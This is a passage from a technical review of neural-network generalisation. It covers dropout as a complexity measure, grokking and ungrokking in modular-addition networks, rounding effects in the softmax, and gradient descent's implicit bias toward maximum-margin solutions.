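The second-order approximation breaks down in the example above, where the approximate penalty peaks and then falls towards zero as the scale grows, while the exact penalty keeps rising. Wager and colleagues note that the approximation tends to underestimate the penalty for very confident predictions. Helmbold and Long attribute this to the size of the noise, since switching off a feature with a large weight changes the logits too much for a second-order approximation. Anyone using the formula to measure the complexity of highly confident networks could therefore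 mistake confidence for simplicity, as with the sharpness measures in the previous section.

The approximation still helps show which functions dropout prefers. Dropping a feature that is already zero has no effect, so its weight adds to the penalty only on examples where the feature is active. Weight decay penalises a weight equally however often its feature is active. Wager and colleagues tested this difference on artificial data in which 50 rare features, each active 4% of the time, carried all the signal, while 1,000 other features were irrelevant but always active. With 75 training examples, dropout reached 73% accuracy on test examples with at least one active rare feature, compared with 66% for weight decay. Over all test examples, the accuracies were 55% and 53%. A low dropout penalty and a low parameter norm therefore correspond to different assumptions about the data.

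### What changes in deeper networks

The simple formula for squared loss assumes that the units feed directly into a linear output. If dropout also affects earlier layers, a ReLU can turn zero-mean noise into a shift in the average output. The penalty then depends on the labels, because the shift may move the output towards or away from the target.

The dropout penalty can be negative. In an example by Helmbold and Long, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and all weights equal to 1 receives the inputs 1 and −1. The inputs cancel, so the output is 0, and with a target of 8 the squared error is 64. When dropout removes only the negative input, the output becomes 8. The average loss over all masks is 54, so the penalty is −10. This happens because the network fits its data badly. It is less of a concern for networks that already fit their training data, since noise cannot reduce a squared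 error of zero.

Helmbold and Long also find that the dropout penalty can grow exponentially with depth in cases where the weight-decay penalty grows about linearly. They suggest that the dropout penalty may better reflect how rich a deep network's behaviour is. However, the output of the networks they construct also grows exponentially, and depth adds little to the penalty in these networks when the output is held fixed. With 16 inputs, 1,024 units per layer and q = 0.5, their formula implies that the penalty is 6.4% of the squared output with one hidden layer and 7.2% with nine.

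### Equal contributions and the path norm

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, describe exactly what the penalty favours in linear networks with one hidden layer. They assume squared loss and isotropic inputs, meaning that the input features are uncorrelated and have the same average square. The average penalty is then

q/(1 − q) × Σ |uᵢ|² |vᵢ|²,

where |vᵢ| and |uᵢ| are the lengths of unit i's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. They prove that at every global optimum, the product |uᵢ||vᵢ| is the same for all hidden units. Dropout therefore prefers many units with limited influence to a few important ones.

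Their results also imply that the smallest dropout penalty for computing a given linear function with N hidden units is q/(1 − q) × T²/N, where T is the sum of the singular values of the function's matrix. The smallest squared norm for the same function is 2T, by the formula of Dai and colleagues. Dropout and weight decay therefore rank these functions in the same order at a fixed width, but doubling the width halves the dropout penalty and leaves the norm unchanged.

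*Dropout* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss and dropout on the hidden layer. If the inputs are isotropic and symmetric around zero, the average penalty is proportional to the squared ℓ2 path norm, which uses the squares of the weights along each path. Real images do not satisfy these conditions, because their pixel values are never negative and neighbouring pixels are correlated.

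Without such conditions, a low dropout penalty does not imply small weights. Arora and colleagues prove that for any number C, there is a distribution of inputs of length 1 on which a single ReLU unit can have a weight norm above C and a root-mean-square output of at most 1. For instance, a weight of 1,000 contributes at most 1 if the input it multiplies never exceeds 0.001. The dropout penalty therefore measures complexity on the data the network receives, whereas the path norm and parameter norm depend only on the weights. This may make the dropout penalty better at predicting performance on similar data, but a network with such a large weight could change its output drastically if the input to that weight grew.

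### The separate effect of noisy updates

Besides imposing the penalty, dropout adds noise to the gradient, because standard dropout uses one random mask per example in each update. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated this noise from the penalty by averaging the loss over k masks before each update. The expected objective is the same for every k, but the noise from the masks shrinks as k grows.

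They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on two small text datasets. Validation performance worsened as k increased, so the noise had been helping. When they added suitable artificial noise to the updates that used several masks, performance returned to the level of standard dropout.

They also replaced dropout with a computed approximation of its penalty, similar to the formula by Wager and colleagues. They compared the methods on Penn Treebank, which has about 0.9 million words and symbols, using perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, where lower is better. The best validation perplexity was 112.0 with weight decay, 84.5 with the approximate penalty alone and 73.8 with standard dropout. Adding noise to the approximate penalty lowered perplexity to 73.0. The penalty's factor for uncertainty also mattered, since a penalty that treated confident and uncertain predictions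 alike only lowered perplexity to 108.8.

The effect of the noise depended on the amount of data. For a transformer trained on all of WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens, perplexity was 23.4 with one mask and 23.1 with four, compared with 29.5 without regularisation. On a fifth of the data, perplexity was 46.1 with one mask and 47.4 with four. Dropout's success on small datasets is therefore weaker evidence for the dropout penalty as a complexity measure, because part of the benefit comes from noise that the penalty does not measure.

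### Switching off units in trained networks

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested the robustness of trained networks directly. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, with varying fractions of the labels shuffled. They then set more and more units to zero in random order and recorded the training accuracy. In the convolutional networks, they zeroed whole channels in the last three layers only. The networks fitted nearly all their training labels, so accuracy started near 100% before falling to chance.

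Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels, although a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always mean an earlier loss. Adding random noise to all the units gave a similar result on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Morcos and colleagues explain the difference by description length. Memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something the network needs.

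The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying the initial weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best were more robust to losing channels than the five that generalised worst. The networks fell into separate clusters, which could have produced much of the overall relationship, but there was also a correlation within clusters.

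In another test, they trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of training settings. The area under the accuracy curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they used this area to choose among 48 random combinations, they picked one of the best five 83% of the time, and the chosen network's test accuracy averaged 1 percentage point below the best of the 48. These are strong results for a measure that needs no held-out data. Still, training settings can affect robustness and generalisation separately, so the correlation does not show that robustness causes good generalisation.

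Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) finds that most units matter mainly for a subset of classes, and that accuracy on individual classes depends on specific units. Removing a unit affected overall accuracy only slightly more than removing a random direction from the layer's activity.

### Dropout robustness during grokking

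In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) measured robustness to dropout while a small network learned to add numbers modulo 53. The network had 256 hidden ReLU units and trained on half of all pairs of numbers, with strong weight decay and no dropout. At various points in training they froze the weights, switched off units at rates from 0 to 0.9, and recorded accuracy on the test pairs.

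| Passes through the training data | Test accuracy under dropout |
|---|---|
| Up to about 500 | Near zero at every dropout rate |
| 1,000 | Rising without dropout, but sensitive to even small rates |
| About 1,500 | Largely unaffected below a rate of 0.2, with no substantial loss until 0.5 |

Salah and Yevick also ran the test set through the network 100 times at a dropout rate of 0.3. The variance of the test accuracy was negligible during memorisation, rose sharply as generalisation began, and fell back to almost zero once test accuracy reached its maximum. They propose using the variance and the robustness curve to predict grokking.

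The growing robustness between 1,000 and 1,500 passes fits the idea that the generalising solution spreads its computation over many units. But the experiment does not allow a comparison with the memorising solution, because test accuracy before generalisation was already near zero and dropout could not lower it much further, however fragile the memorised answers were. A fair comparison would use training accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues did. The peak in variance is also weak evidence of a special transition, because accuracy cannot vary much when it is close to 0% or 100%, so some peak is likely whenever it passes through intermediate values.

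### Redundancy, width and simplicity

A network can be robust to dropout because it computes something simple, or because it holds many copies of something complicated. In the earlier example with contributions of +3 and −1, suppose ten units that contribute +0.3 each replace the first unit, and ten that contribute −0.1 each replace the second. If each copy has the original unit's incoming and outgoing weights divided by √10, the function and the parameter norm stay the same. At q = 0.5, however, the share of masks that reverse the answer falls from 25% to 1.7%. The best scale rises from 0.37 to about 4.3, which raises the confidence without dropout from 68% to 99.98%. Dropout therefore limits confidence much less in a redundant network, even though the network computes the same function up to scale.

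Networks can acquire such redundancy in training. Morcos and colleagues argued that a memorising network could guard against dropout by copying information to several units, but would make only as many copies as the training dropout rate required. To test this, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST with true or random labels at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both kinds of network lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the rate used in training. They differed only beyond that point, where the networks with random labels lost accuracy much faster, while those with true labels were similarly robust whatever their training rate.

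In the same study, batch normalisation consistently made CIFAR-10 networks more robust. Differences in robustness between networks of different designs may therefore reflect the designs rather than the complexity of what the networks learned.

Width causes a similar problem, because the penalty for a fixed output falls as the number of units rises. Arora and colleagues account for this in their generalisation bound, which depends on the sum of the units' typical absolute contributions to the output. That sum is at most

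√(N × Σ hᵢ²),

where N is the number of hidden units and hᵢ now stands for unit i's root-mean-square contribution over the data. Multiplying the sum of squares by the width gives 16 both for one unit contributing 4 and for four units contributing 1. The correction therefore removes the reward for spreading. In this example it also removes the difference between dropout and weight decay, since the sum of absolute contributions is half the balanced squared norm.

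Arora and colleagues' experiments on film ratings are consistent with the effect of width. They predicted missing ratings with a product of two matrices and applied dropout to the components connecting them. Of the four dropout rates they tried, 0.1 gave the lowest test error with 30 components and 0.4 gave the lowest with 190. In two-layer networks that distinguished handwritten fours from sevens, higher dropout rates reduced the generalisation gap at every width, but the gap grew with width at each rate.

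At a fixed width, redundancy may be a sign of simplicity, because a solution that needs fewer units leaves room for more copies. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, a generalising solution needs 20 of them, and a memorising solution needs 200. The layer has room for 50 copies of the first but only 5 of the second. If dropout turns off each unit with probability 1/2, a given part of the memorising solution loses all 5 copies with probability 1/32, so on average about six of its 200 parts are missing. The probability of losing a given part of the generalising solution is below 10⁻¹⁵.

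This argument holds only if training fills the spare units with copies. Dropout encourages this, but weight decay does not always do so, and a solution that needs only 20 units may use only those 20 and be fragile under dropout. In Arora and colleagues' digit networks, even plain stochastic gradient descent spread the units' contributions fairly evenly, and higher dropout rates made them more even. Robustness comparisons are therefore most informative between networks of the same width and design, trained in the same way and tested at dropout rates above any used in training.

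## Memorising and generalising solutions in grokking experiments

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and generalises only much later, so researchers can compare the complexity of two solutions that fit the same data. Power and co-workers described the effect in 2021 in networks trained on small algorithmic tasks.

### Addition modulo 113

The best-studied task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Varma and colleagues used a one-layer transformer and computed every update from the whole training set.

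Nanda and co-workers had already worked out the method that such a network uses once it generalises. The network represents each number as an angle, at a few different frequencies, and combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum. Each possible answer c then receives the logit

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with the sum running over the chosen frequencies k.

Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer, while at least some are usually much smaller for a wrong answer. Varma and colleagues attributed the part of the logits with this form to the generalising circuit and the rest to the memorising circuit. They warn that this tends to overestimate the generalising circuit when both circuits are present.

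In one randomly chosen run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm was at its highest. Over the next 1,300 steps, the correct logits from both circuits rose while the norm fell, so the network was becoming more efficient. By then the generalising circuit's logit had overtaken the memorising circuit's, but the test loss did not begin to fall until around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. In an interview with Filan, Varma said such a lag occurs because the memorising circuit gives confident wrong answers on test examples. He said these must weaken a great deal before even the generalising circuit's least confident answers can outweigh them.

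The generalising circuit probably develops slowly because its parts depend on one another. Sines and cosines are useful only after later layers combine them, and the combination is useful only after the last layer turns it into logits. While each part is weak, the gradient that would strengthen the others is also weak. By contrast, a network can memorise each example independently, so each small step lowers the loss immediately. Varma adds that there must be some gradient towards the generalising circuit from the start, though he considers the reason for it an open question. The most plausible explanation he has heard is that the random initial weights already contain faint versions of the circuit.

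### Why memorising loses efficiency as data is added

Varma and colleagues argue that the size of the training set determines whether the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one. Suppose a network has learned n examples as efficiently as possible and is then given one more. If it already predicts the new label, its efficiency stays the same. If it gets the label wrong, it needs extra norm to correct the mistake. Learning the extra example cannot make the network more efficient, because any more efficient solution would also have been better for the original n examples.

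The efficiency of a generalising circuit for addition does not depend on the training set size n, because the circuit correctly predicts the label of every new example. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new label wrong, so its efficiency keeps falling as n grows.

How fast it falls depends on how the network stores the examples. Suppose it uses separate weights for each one. If a norm of p gives one example a margin of k₁p^κ, where κ is the power with which the margin grows, then n examples need a total norm of p√n. The memorising circuit's efficiency is therefore

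k₁ × n^(−κ/2).

With κ = 2, doubling the training set halves it. Let k_g be the generalising circuit's efficiency. The two circuits are equally efficient when

n = (k₁/k_g)^(2/κ).

Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. With κ = 2 and k₁ a thousand times k_g, it is 1,000 examples. Below it, weight decay favours memorising even if a generalising solution exists. If a task has few possible inputs, the critical size may exceed the number of examples that exist, and then no training set is large enough for weight decay to favour generalising.

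The formula does not include the strength of weight decay, α. A stronger penalty reduces the margins of both circuits but does not change their ranking. This relies on both margins growing with the same power of the norm. If the powers differed, the circuit that is more efficient at a margin of 5 might be less efficient at a margin of 20, and the critical size would then depend on α.

### Measuring efficiency

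To test the argument, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on entirely random labels, which can only be memorised. They trained others on large sets of true labels and kept those in which the trigonometric form accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. In both groups they varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, which determines the initial weights. They then compared runs whose correct logits were similar in size.

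As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, while the norm that generalising networks needed stayed the same, as predicted.

Random labels are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for memorised true labels. A network that memorises true sums can reuse the answer stored for 100 + 20 when given 20 + 100. In a training set of 1,000 random pairs, however, only about 8% of the pairs also appear in reverse order, so the network still has to memorise almost as many answers.

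The results varied widely between seeds. Memorising networks had a much wider range of norms than generalising ones, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less norm than the generalising circuit. Among generalising networks, the variation hid the relation between norm and logit except in runs with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay.

Filan found this surprising, since there should not be many ways to add two numbers, and he would have guessed that all frequencies are about equally complex. Varma and colleagues suspect that the choice of frequencies matters, and the formula for the logits supports this. With any single frequency, the right answer's logit is only 0.0015 higher than that of the closest wrong answer. All single frequencies are equivalent because 113 is prime, so changing the frequency only relabels the numbers.

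Some pairs of frequencies produce larger margins than others. With cosines of the same size, the smallest margin is 0.0077 for frequencies 1 and 2 but 0.17, or 22 times as large, for 1 and 15. The margin is larger for 1 and 15 because wrong answers that get nearly the same value as the correct one from one cosine get clearly lower values from the other. Real networks may use more frequencies, which probably narrows the difference, but two networks with the same general method can still differ in efficiency.

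### Ungrokking

If a network that has already generalised continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, the memorising circuit becomes more efficient than the generalising one. Varma and colleagues predicted that the network would then return to memorising, which they call ungrokking. To test this, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset and measured accuracy on the pairs left out.

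After this second stage, test accuracy dropped sharply from close to 100% to nearly zero once the subset was smaller than a certain size, although training accuracy remained perfect. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The paper repeats the experiment on nine other arithmetic and symmetry tasks. Test accuracy fell in many of them, often to almost zero, and for most tasks the transition did not depend on weight decay.

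Networks often lose an ability when they train on new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In ungrokking, however, every example in the second stage had also been in the first, and the network already classified it correctly. Ungrokking also counts against two other explanations of grokking. One is that grokking happens when the network finds the right representation of the numbers, and the other is that the weights change at random until they reach a generalising solution. Varma points out that the network already has the representation and the solution when the second stage begins, so neither explains why it would lose them.

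The theory predicts a transition but not its location, as Varma confirmed when Filan asked. The transition's independence from weight decay may also be a weaker test than it appears, because the optimiser, AdamW, makes margins insensitive to weight decay. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant ε. Barron and colleagues show that once gradients are much smaller than ε, AdamW with weight decay λ acts like a penalty of strength ελ on squared weights. With λ = 1 and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, margins in their addition networks settled at 17.9, close to the predicted log(1/ε) = 18.4. By the same reasoning, weight decay ten times weaker would raise the margin by only about 2.3. Such a small change might not move the transition noticeably, even if the two circuits' margins grew with somewhat different powers of the norm.

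### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the memorising and generalising circuits are about equally efficient, and training might settle on a mixture of the two. Test accuracy would then rise long after the network had fitted its training data, but only part of the way. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Their theory allows it but does not guarantee it, because the two circuits coexist at the minimum of the loss only if κ is below 2.

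The researchers looked for intermediate test accuracy in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size because grokking takes far longer as the dataset shrinks. At least six runs clearly ended with intermediate test accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of passes through the data and then generalised fully. One run with 1,532 examples remained at about 55% for ten million passes, then jumped to 100% as its parameter norm suddenly dropped.

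Varma and colleagues suggest that each jump happens when the network learns a more efficient generalising circuit. They also guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalised fully with more training. If so, those runs were not at a stable balance between memorising and generalising, and are only weak evidence that a mixture of the two can last.

The ungrokking runs give better evidence, because networks that start from a generalising solution settle much faster. Some of them ended at intermediate accuracy. As the dataset grew, the ratio of the generalising circuit's correct logit to the memorising circuit's rose steadily, over six orders of magnitude. The two-circuit calculation gives a way to interpret this. If each memorised example has its own weights, the ratio of the two margins at the minimum is proportional to

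n^(κ/(2 − κ)).

The datasets in these runs ranged from 390 to 1,494 examples, a factor of 3.8. A millionfold change in the ratio over that range requires an exponent of about 10, and therefore a κ of about 1.8, just below the threshold at which mixtures disappear. With that exponent, a 14% larger dataset changes the ratio from 1:2 to 2:1, which would explain why semi-grokking is hard to find. The estimate is rough because the method for separating the circuits' logits is imperfect and real circuits share weights.

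The two kinds of experiment give different estimates of the critical dataset size. One run from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while ungrokking runs reached that level with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

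They also found that, on the same small datasets, networks that started from a generalising solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from scratch had not reached the better solution.

### Which predictions apply to other complexity measures

The argument about dataset size does not depend on the parameter norm. It needs a complexity measure that gets worse with each memorised example, and a training process that selects the least complex solution. In the interview with Filan, Varma named several candidates:

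- how much of the network's limited capacity a circuit uses;
- how well it withstands interference from other circuits;
- how well it withstands dropout;
- how easy it is to find, measured by how often it occurs among random initial weights or among the weights that training tends to reach.

How easy each type of solution is to find follows the same pattern as its norm. If random networks guessed labels independently, each extra example would divide the share of weight settings that memorise the training set by 113. The share that implements addition would stay the same, so it would eventually be larger.

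For dropout, suppose a layer has N hidden units and a memorising circuit divides them equally among n examples. An output of 4 on any example then comes from N/n units. With half the units switched off at random, the squared-loss formula from the previous section gives a penalty of 16n/N, which is proportional to n. A generalising circuit can use all its units for every example, so its penalty need not grow with n.

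Whether two circuits coexist depends on how the complexity measure increases with the margin. The next table assumes that each circuit and each memorised example has its own weights or units.

| Complexity measure | Cost of memorising n examples at a fixed margin | Division with the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Squared parameter norm | Proportional to n | A mixture if κ is below 2, otherwise one circuit |
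| Dropout penalty for squared loss | Proportional to n | A mixture |
| Number of weights in use | Proportional to n | One circuit |

The dropout penalty grows with the square of the margin, as the squared norm does when κ = 1, so the first small contribution from a second circuit adds almost nothing to the penalty. The number of weights in use does not depend on the size of the margin a circuit produces, so by that measure keeping a second circuit is always wasteful. Filan suggested that semi-grokking might be more likely with the parameter norm than with dropout robustness. For squared loss, the calculation suggests the opposite, at least in deep networks, though the dropout penalty for cross-entropy behaves differently at high confidence.

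Filan proposed testing the wider theory directly by taking a network that groks without weight decay, continuing to train it on data subsets of different sizes, and looking for a size below which it ungroks. Varma agreed that the theory predicts such a threshold but cautioned that dataset size may not be the right variable for every complexity measure. Filan added that dropout robustness may be harder for gradient descent to improve than the parameter norm. The network could therefore fail to ungrok because training never reached the least complex solution, even if the complexity argument was correct.

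Varma also predicted that if κ is below 2, some memorisation would remain however much data the network has, leaving a small gap between training and test performance. Measurements of the two circuits' efficiencies should then predict the size of the gap for any dataset.

He doubts that semi-grokking will appear in realistic tasks, because it needs two distinct families of circuits with nearly equal efficiency and nothing in between. A language model uses many circuits at once, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect these circuits to differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop, which would smooth out any sudden transition.

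### Grokking without weight decay

Grokking also occurs without weight decay, although it is slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, which they consider incomplete but not incorrect. They suggest that another pressure, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent, also favours the generalising circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on both. Weakening weight decay would then slow grokking without preventing it, as experiments have found. This suggestion is hard to refute while the other pressure is unspecified, so ungrokking without weight decay would be valuable evidence.

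In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, researchers Kaarel and Dmitry discuss the idea that grokking on modular addition requires explicit regularisation, which they consider a persistent myth. In many experiments Dmitry ran on the task with Nina Rimsky, efficiently designed networks often generalised immediately without regularisation, and adding it worsened the results in some networks with frozen layers. He suggests that small initial weights can replace regularisation, since training then starts closer to solutions with a small norm and needs fewer steps to reach them.

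Dmitry uses "grokking" for any sudden improvement on new data. In most of the networks he studied, this improvement came well before training accuracy passed 50%. This is consistent with the account by Varma and colleagues, in which generalisation is delayed only if the generalising circuit develops more slowly than the memorising one. Dmitry thinks the explanation that efficient general circuits compete with easily learned memorising ones is largely correct for modular addition.

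### Rounding errors in the softmax

Prieto and colleagues give a different reason why grokking often fails without weight decay, which they call softmax collapse. Once growing logits push an example's margin past the rounding limit of computer arithmetic, the gradient for the correct logit becomes zero. The wrong logits still receive small gradients, but useful learning stops.

A network with two hidden layers was trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs as training data, test accuracy never rose above chance. With more data, it rose until collapse set in. Calculating the softmax in 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic delayed collapse, and test accuracy rose further. Setting the correct class's gradient to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is good evidence that the missing gradient was the cause.

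Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. With this replacement, called StableMax, networks grokked modular addition, a parity task and a set of 200 handwritten digits without regularisation. Their parameter norms rose substantially in the process, so grokking does not require a falling norm.

Efficiency compares the norm with the margin, and the logits were growing too, so the rising norm does not show that these networks became less efficient. StableMax also changes the loss. On a confidently classified example with negative wrong logits, multiplying all logits by a large c divides the loss by about c², whereas softmax cross-entropy falls exponentially. The theorem by Rosset and colleagues, which links a vanishing penalty to the largest normalised margin, does not cover losses that fall this slowly, so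 a preference for large margins in that exact sense cannot be assumed here.

In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so updates could no longer lower the loss just by scaling up the weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. They conclude that weight decay helps mainly by counteracting this scaling and the rounding errors that follow.

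This result is also compatible with the efficiency explanation. Under plain gradient descent, a small step perpendicular to the weights leaves their norm almost unchanged. The network can then lower its loss only by finding a more efficient solution, one that gets better margins from the same norm. Ungrokking is harder to explain by scaling and rounding alone. If weight decay only prevented numerical problems, it would not explain why a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained on a smaller dataset that it already fits.

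Barron and colleagues removed the rounding error without changing the loss. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, a network using the standard calculation reached 61% test accuracy, then fell to 23% when its margins reached the 32-bit limit. With the corrected calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85%. This confirms Prieto and colleagues' claim that rounding can halt generalisation, and shows that StableMax is not the only way to prevent this. Rounding is unlikely to explain the results of Varma and colleagues, who, according to Barron and colleagues, used 64-bit arithmetic to avoid such problems.

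The delay in generalisation also depends on how easily the network can memorise. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual input, which has a separate position for every number, with a random 14-digit binary code for each number. This made memorising harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation. The same arithmetic can therefore be learned with or without grokking, depending on how the numbers are presented to the network.

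Their account also explains why some shallow networks grok without regularisation when trained with squared error. Squared error increases when a logit rises past its target, so training does not keep pushing the logits up. However, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, which suggests that continued logit growth is only part of the problem.

### Learning rate and optimiser

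An explanation based on the lowest total loss covers little of the path training takes, and Dmitry reports that this path matters a great deal. In his experiments with Rimsky, grokking was faster and more reliable with a fairly high learning rate, and the best rate depended on the network and the size of the prime. The Adam optimiser worked significantly better than stochastic gradient descent. At lower learning rates, the network was more likely to get stuck in a memorising solution, even when it was trained for proportionally longer.

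A possible reason, according to Kaarel and Dmitry, is that each memorised example relies on its own small adjustment of the weights, so a large step that improves one example can disrupt another. A generalising circuit works for all the examples, and their gradients mostly point in similar directions. Large or noisy steps would then push the network out of memorising solutions more often than out of generalising ones. Dmitry is unsure whether networks with a low learning rate are permanently stuck or would generalise after an extremely long time. Noise from small batches cannot be essential, since Varma, Prieto and Barron, each with colleagues, trained networks that generalised using the whole training set for every update.

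One explanation for the delay between memorisation and generalisation is the slingshot mechanism, which Thilak and co-workers described in 2022. After a network has memorised its data, the training loss repeatedly spikes, and test accuracy sometimes jumps at the same time. Barron and colleagues trace these spikes to rounding. While every margin is above the rounding limit, the gradients almost vanish, and so does the Adam optimiser's running estimate of their typical size. When weight decay or a leftover update pulls a few margins back below the limit, their gradients return. Adam then divides them by this tiny estimate and takes a huge step.

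Correcting the calculation removed the spikes. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, all five corrected networks grokked faster than the uncorrected ones and reached 100% test accuracy, while the uncorrected networks averaged 94%. Spikes hindered generalisation in this setting, but they can appear helpful in networks that have a normalisation layer before the output and no weight decay, because each spike enlarges the weights and so reduces the effective learning rate.

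The learning rate may well still have an effect after this correction. If it does, that would show that training does not always select the most efficient circuit, as Varma and colleagues already found when they compared different starting points. It would not show which circuit is more efficient.

### Initial norm and initial structure

Very large initial weights can also delay generalisation. Liu and co-workers found in 2023 that they cause grokking even on ordinary tasks, because the network memorises quickly and then takes a long time to reduce its norm to a range in which it generalises. Varma and colleagues regard this as consistent with their theory because the large weights cause the slow learning it requires.

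*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) tests whether a small initial norm is enough for fast generalisation. It identifies a subset of weights, called the grokked ticket, in a network that has already generalised, then resets these weights to their initial values and trains them without the others. Because the ticket has a smaller norm than the full network, the paper compares it with full networks whose initial weights are all scaled down to give the same norm. One version matches the sum of squared weights, and another matches the sum of their absolute values.

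The ticket generalised much faster than either matched network. The paper concludes that the weight norm is not enough to explain grokking, and that the delay comes from the time the network needs to find a good structure.

This result is strong evidence against explaining the delay by the initial norm alone. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, which concerns the norm a finished circuit needs for a given margin. Under that explanation, the delay comes from slow learning, which choosing the right weights in advance should speed up. In the same experiment, the parameter norm fell as test accuracy rose, and all the networks approached a similar range. The sums of the parameters' absolute values ended at different levels, so the apparent link between norm and generalisation depended on which norm was measured.

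## Which solutions gradient descent selects

Many networks generalise, and some grok, without weight decay or any other explicit penalty, so the training algorithm itself must favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Researchers have proposed that it favours solutions with a large margin, low rank or low sharpness, or those that fill most of the space of possible weights.

### The maximum-margin direction in linear models

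The large-margin account has the strongest proofs, beginning with linear classifiers. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, assume two classes that some linear classifier separates perfectly. They prove that after t steps of gradient descent on the logistic loss, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches that of ŵ. This direction has the largest possible normalised margin, and weight decay leads to the same one as its strength goes to zero. The starting weights make no difference to it, and neither does the step size, provided it is small enough.

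The exponential shape of the loss explains why gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Each step adds every training input to the weights, scaled by roughly e^−m, where m is the example's margin, so the examples with the smallest margins eventually account for almost all of the gradient. The growing part of the weights is therefore a sum of those examples with positive coefficients, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin classifier.

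The same exponential makes the process slow. With an input of 1 and a single weight w that starts at zero, w grows at the rate e^−w, so it equals log(1 + t) after training time t. The margin here is w itself, so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to it.

A two-weight example shows that the direction of the weights converges more slowly than the loss. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) both belong to the positive class, the loss is the sum of e^−m over the inputs, where m is the margin, and the weights start at zero. Gradient flow gives w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t). The maximum-margin direction has w₂/w₁ = 0.5 and a normalised margin of 0.894.

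| Training time t | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.012 | 0.65 | 0.839 |
| 10⁴ | 0.000125 | 0.575 | 0.867 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0000000125 | 0.538 | 0.881 |

Squaring the training time only halves the distance between w₂/w₁ and its limit, so the margin can keep improving long after the loss has become negligible. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why continuing to train after reaching zero training error can help.

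Their experiment modestly supports this suggestion. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. The validation error fell from 12.4% after 50 passes through the data to 9.1% after 400, then only to 8.9% after 4,000. Most of this improvement came before the network had fitted all its training data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, as expected when confidence grows on examples that the network still misclassifies.

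### What carries over to deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to homogeneous networks that have fitted their training data. They track a smoothed normalised margin, which for a loss equal to the sum of e^−m is

log(1/loss) / P^κ,

where P is the parameter norm and κ is the power with which the margins grow. With n examples, the numerator is at most the smallest margin, and falls short of it by no more than log n. For 50,000 examples this difference is at most 10.8, so it becomes unimportant as the margins grow.

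The smoothed margin never decreases under gradient flow. One part of each update lengthens the weight vector, which brings the smoothed margin closer to the true normalised margin. The other part turns the vector without changing its length, which lowers the loss and so raises log(1/loss) while P stays the same.

Deep networks also approach their limit slowly. Lyu and Li prove that the norm grows like (log t)^(1/κ). With five layers (κ = 5), going from 10⁴ to 10⁸ steps therefore doubles the margins but increases the norm by about 15%. In their MNIST experiments with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the normalised margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. They also report that longer training made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes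 in the input.

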